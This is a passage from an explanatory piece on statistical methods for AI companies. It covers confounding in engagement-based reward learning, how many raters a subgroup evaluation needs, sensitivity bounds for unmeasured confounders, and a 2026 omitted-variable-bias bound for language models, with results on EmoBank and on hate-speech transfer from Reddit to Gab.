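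For engagement data, $r^*$ could itself serve as a reward learned without confounded model choice. But it is reliable only for answers like those in the experiment, and tuning may move a model beyond that range. The proof also covers only single answers, so it would not apply directly to long conversations, such as those with Meta's AI characters, where a user's tastes shape the conversation and so affect later answers.

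The company needs stored prompts, the ability to rerun each model and a period in which some users cannot choose their model. To check whether a model serves a disadvantaged group, it also needs ratings from that group. If 20% of 200 raters belong to the group, only 40 ratings come from it. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the group's average rating would have a standard error of about 0.05, the same size as the difference between models A and B. Recruiting more raters from the group would give a clearer answer than adding thousands of log records.

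### Allowing for unmeasured confounders

A company that cannot run an experiment can still calculate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to change its conclusions. In the slot example, texts naming group A had a click rate 0.8 percentage points higher than other texts. Suppose the company had not recorded slots. A confounder that adds 2 percentage points to the click rate could explain the whole gap if it were 40 percentage points more common among texts naming A. If the company can rule out a confounder that strong, at least part of the gap must have another cause.

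Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, develop a similar calculation for language models. Their problem is predicting how well a model will perform on new data when some differences from the training data are invisible to it, such as the characteristics of the people who wrote or labelled the texts. The error from leaving out these variables has a limit:

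$$\big|L_{\text{estimated}}-L_{\text{true}}\big|\le \rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu$$

$L$ is the model's average loss on the new data. The company can calculate $\sigma$ and $\nu$ from data it has. $\sigma$ measures how much of the outcome its predictions fail to explain, and $\nu$ measures how unevenly it has to weight the training examples to match the new data. The other three quantities depend on the missing variables. $C_Y$ is how much those variables would improve the predictions, $C_D$ is how much they would change the weights, and $\rho$ is how closely those two effects are related.

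Nobody can measure the last three directly, so the company has to choose plausible values. To guide that choice, it can leave out a variable it did record, such as the hour of posting, and calculate how strong its effect would have been if it were missing. If $\rho C_Y C_D$ is 0.1, with $\sigma=0.5$ and $\nu=1.2$, the true loss could be up to 0.06 higher than the estimate. The company can then train the model to minimise this worst case instead of the estimated loss.

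Lin and colleagues tried this on two real datasets. In EmoBank, the models learned to predict how positive a sentence sounded to readers. They were trained on sentences that the writers meant to sound positive and tested on sentences meant to sound more negative. The other test applied a hate-speech detector trained on Reddit to Gab, another social network. In both tests, some allowance for missing variables improved performance over standard adjustment, but too much made it worse.

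The best value of $\rho C_Y C_D$ was about 0.8 for EmoBank and 0.06 for hate speech, a thirteenfold difference. A company therefore cannot copy a setting from another dataset, and a poor choice could reduce accuracy. The method needs no randomised data, but finding the best setting with confidence requires some labels from the new population. The researchers did not test it on engagement logs.

The bound also concerns the average loss, so a model could have a low worst case overall and still serve a small group badly. A company with group labels could calculate a separate bound for each group. Groups that rarely appear in the log would often have wide bounds, because their few records would need large weights. The company could use these wide bounds to decide where to collect randomised ratings first, although the bounds would not correct the reward.
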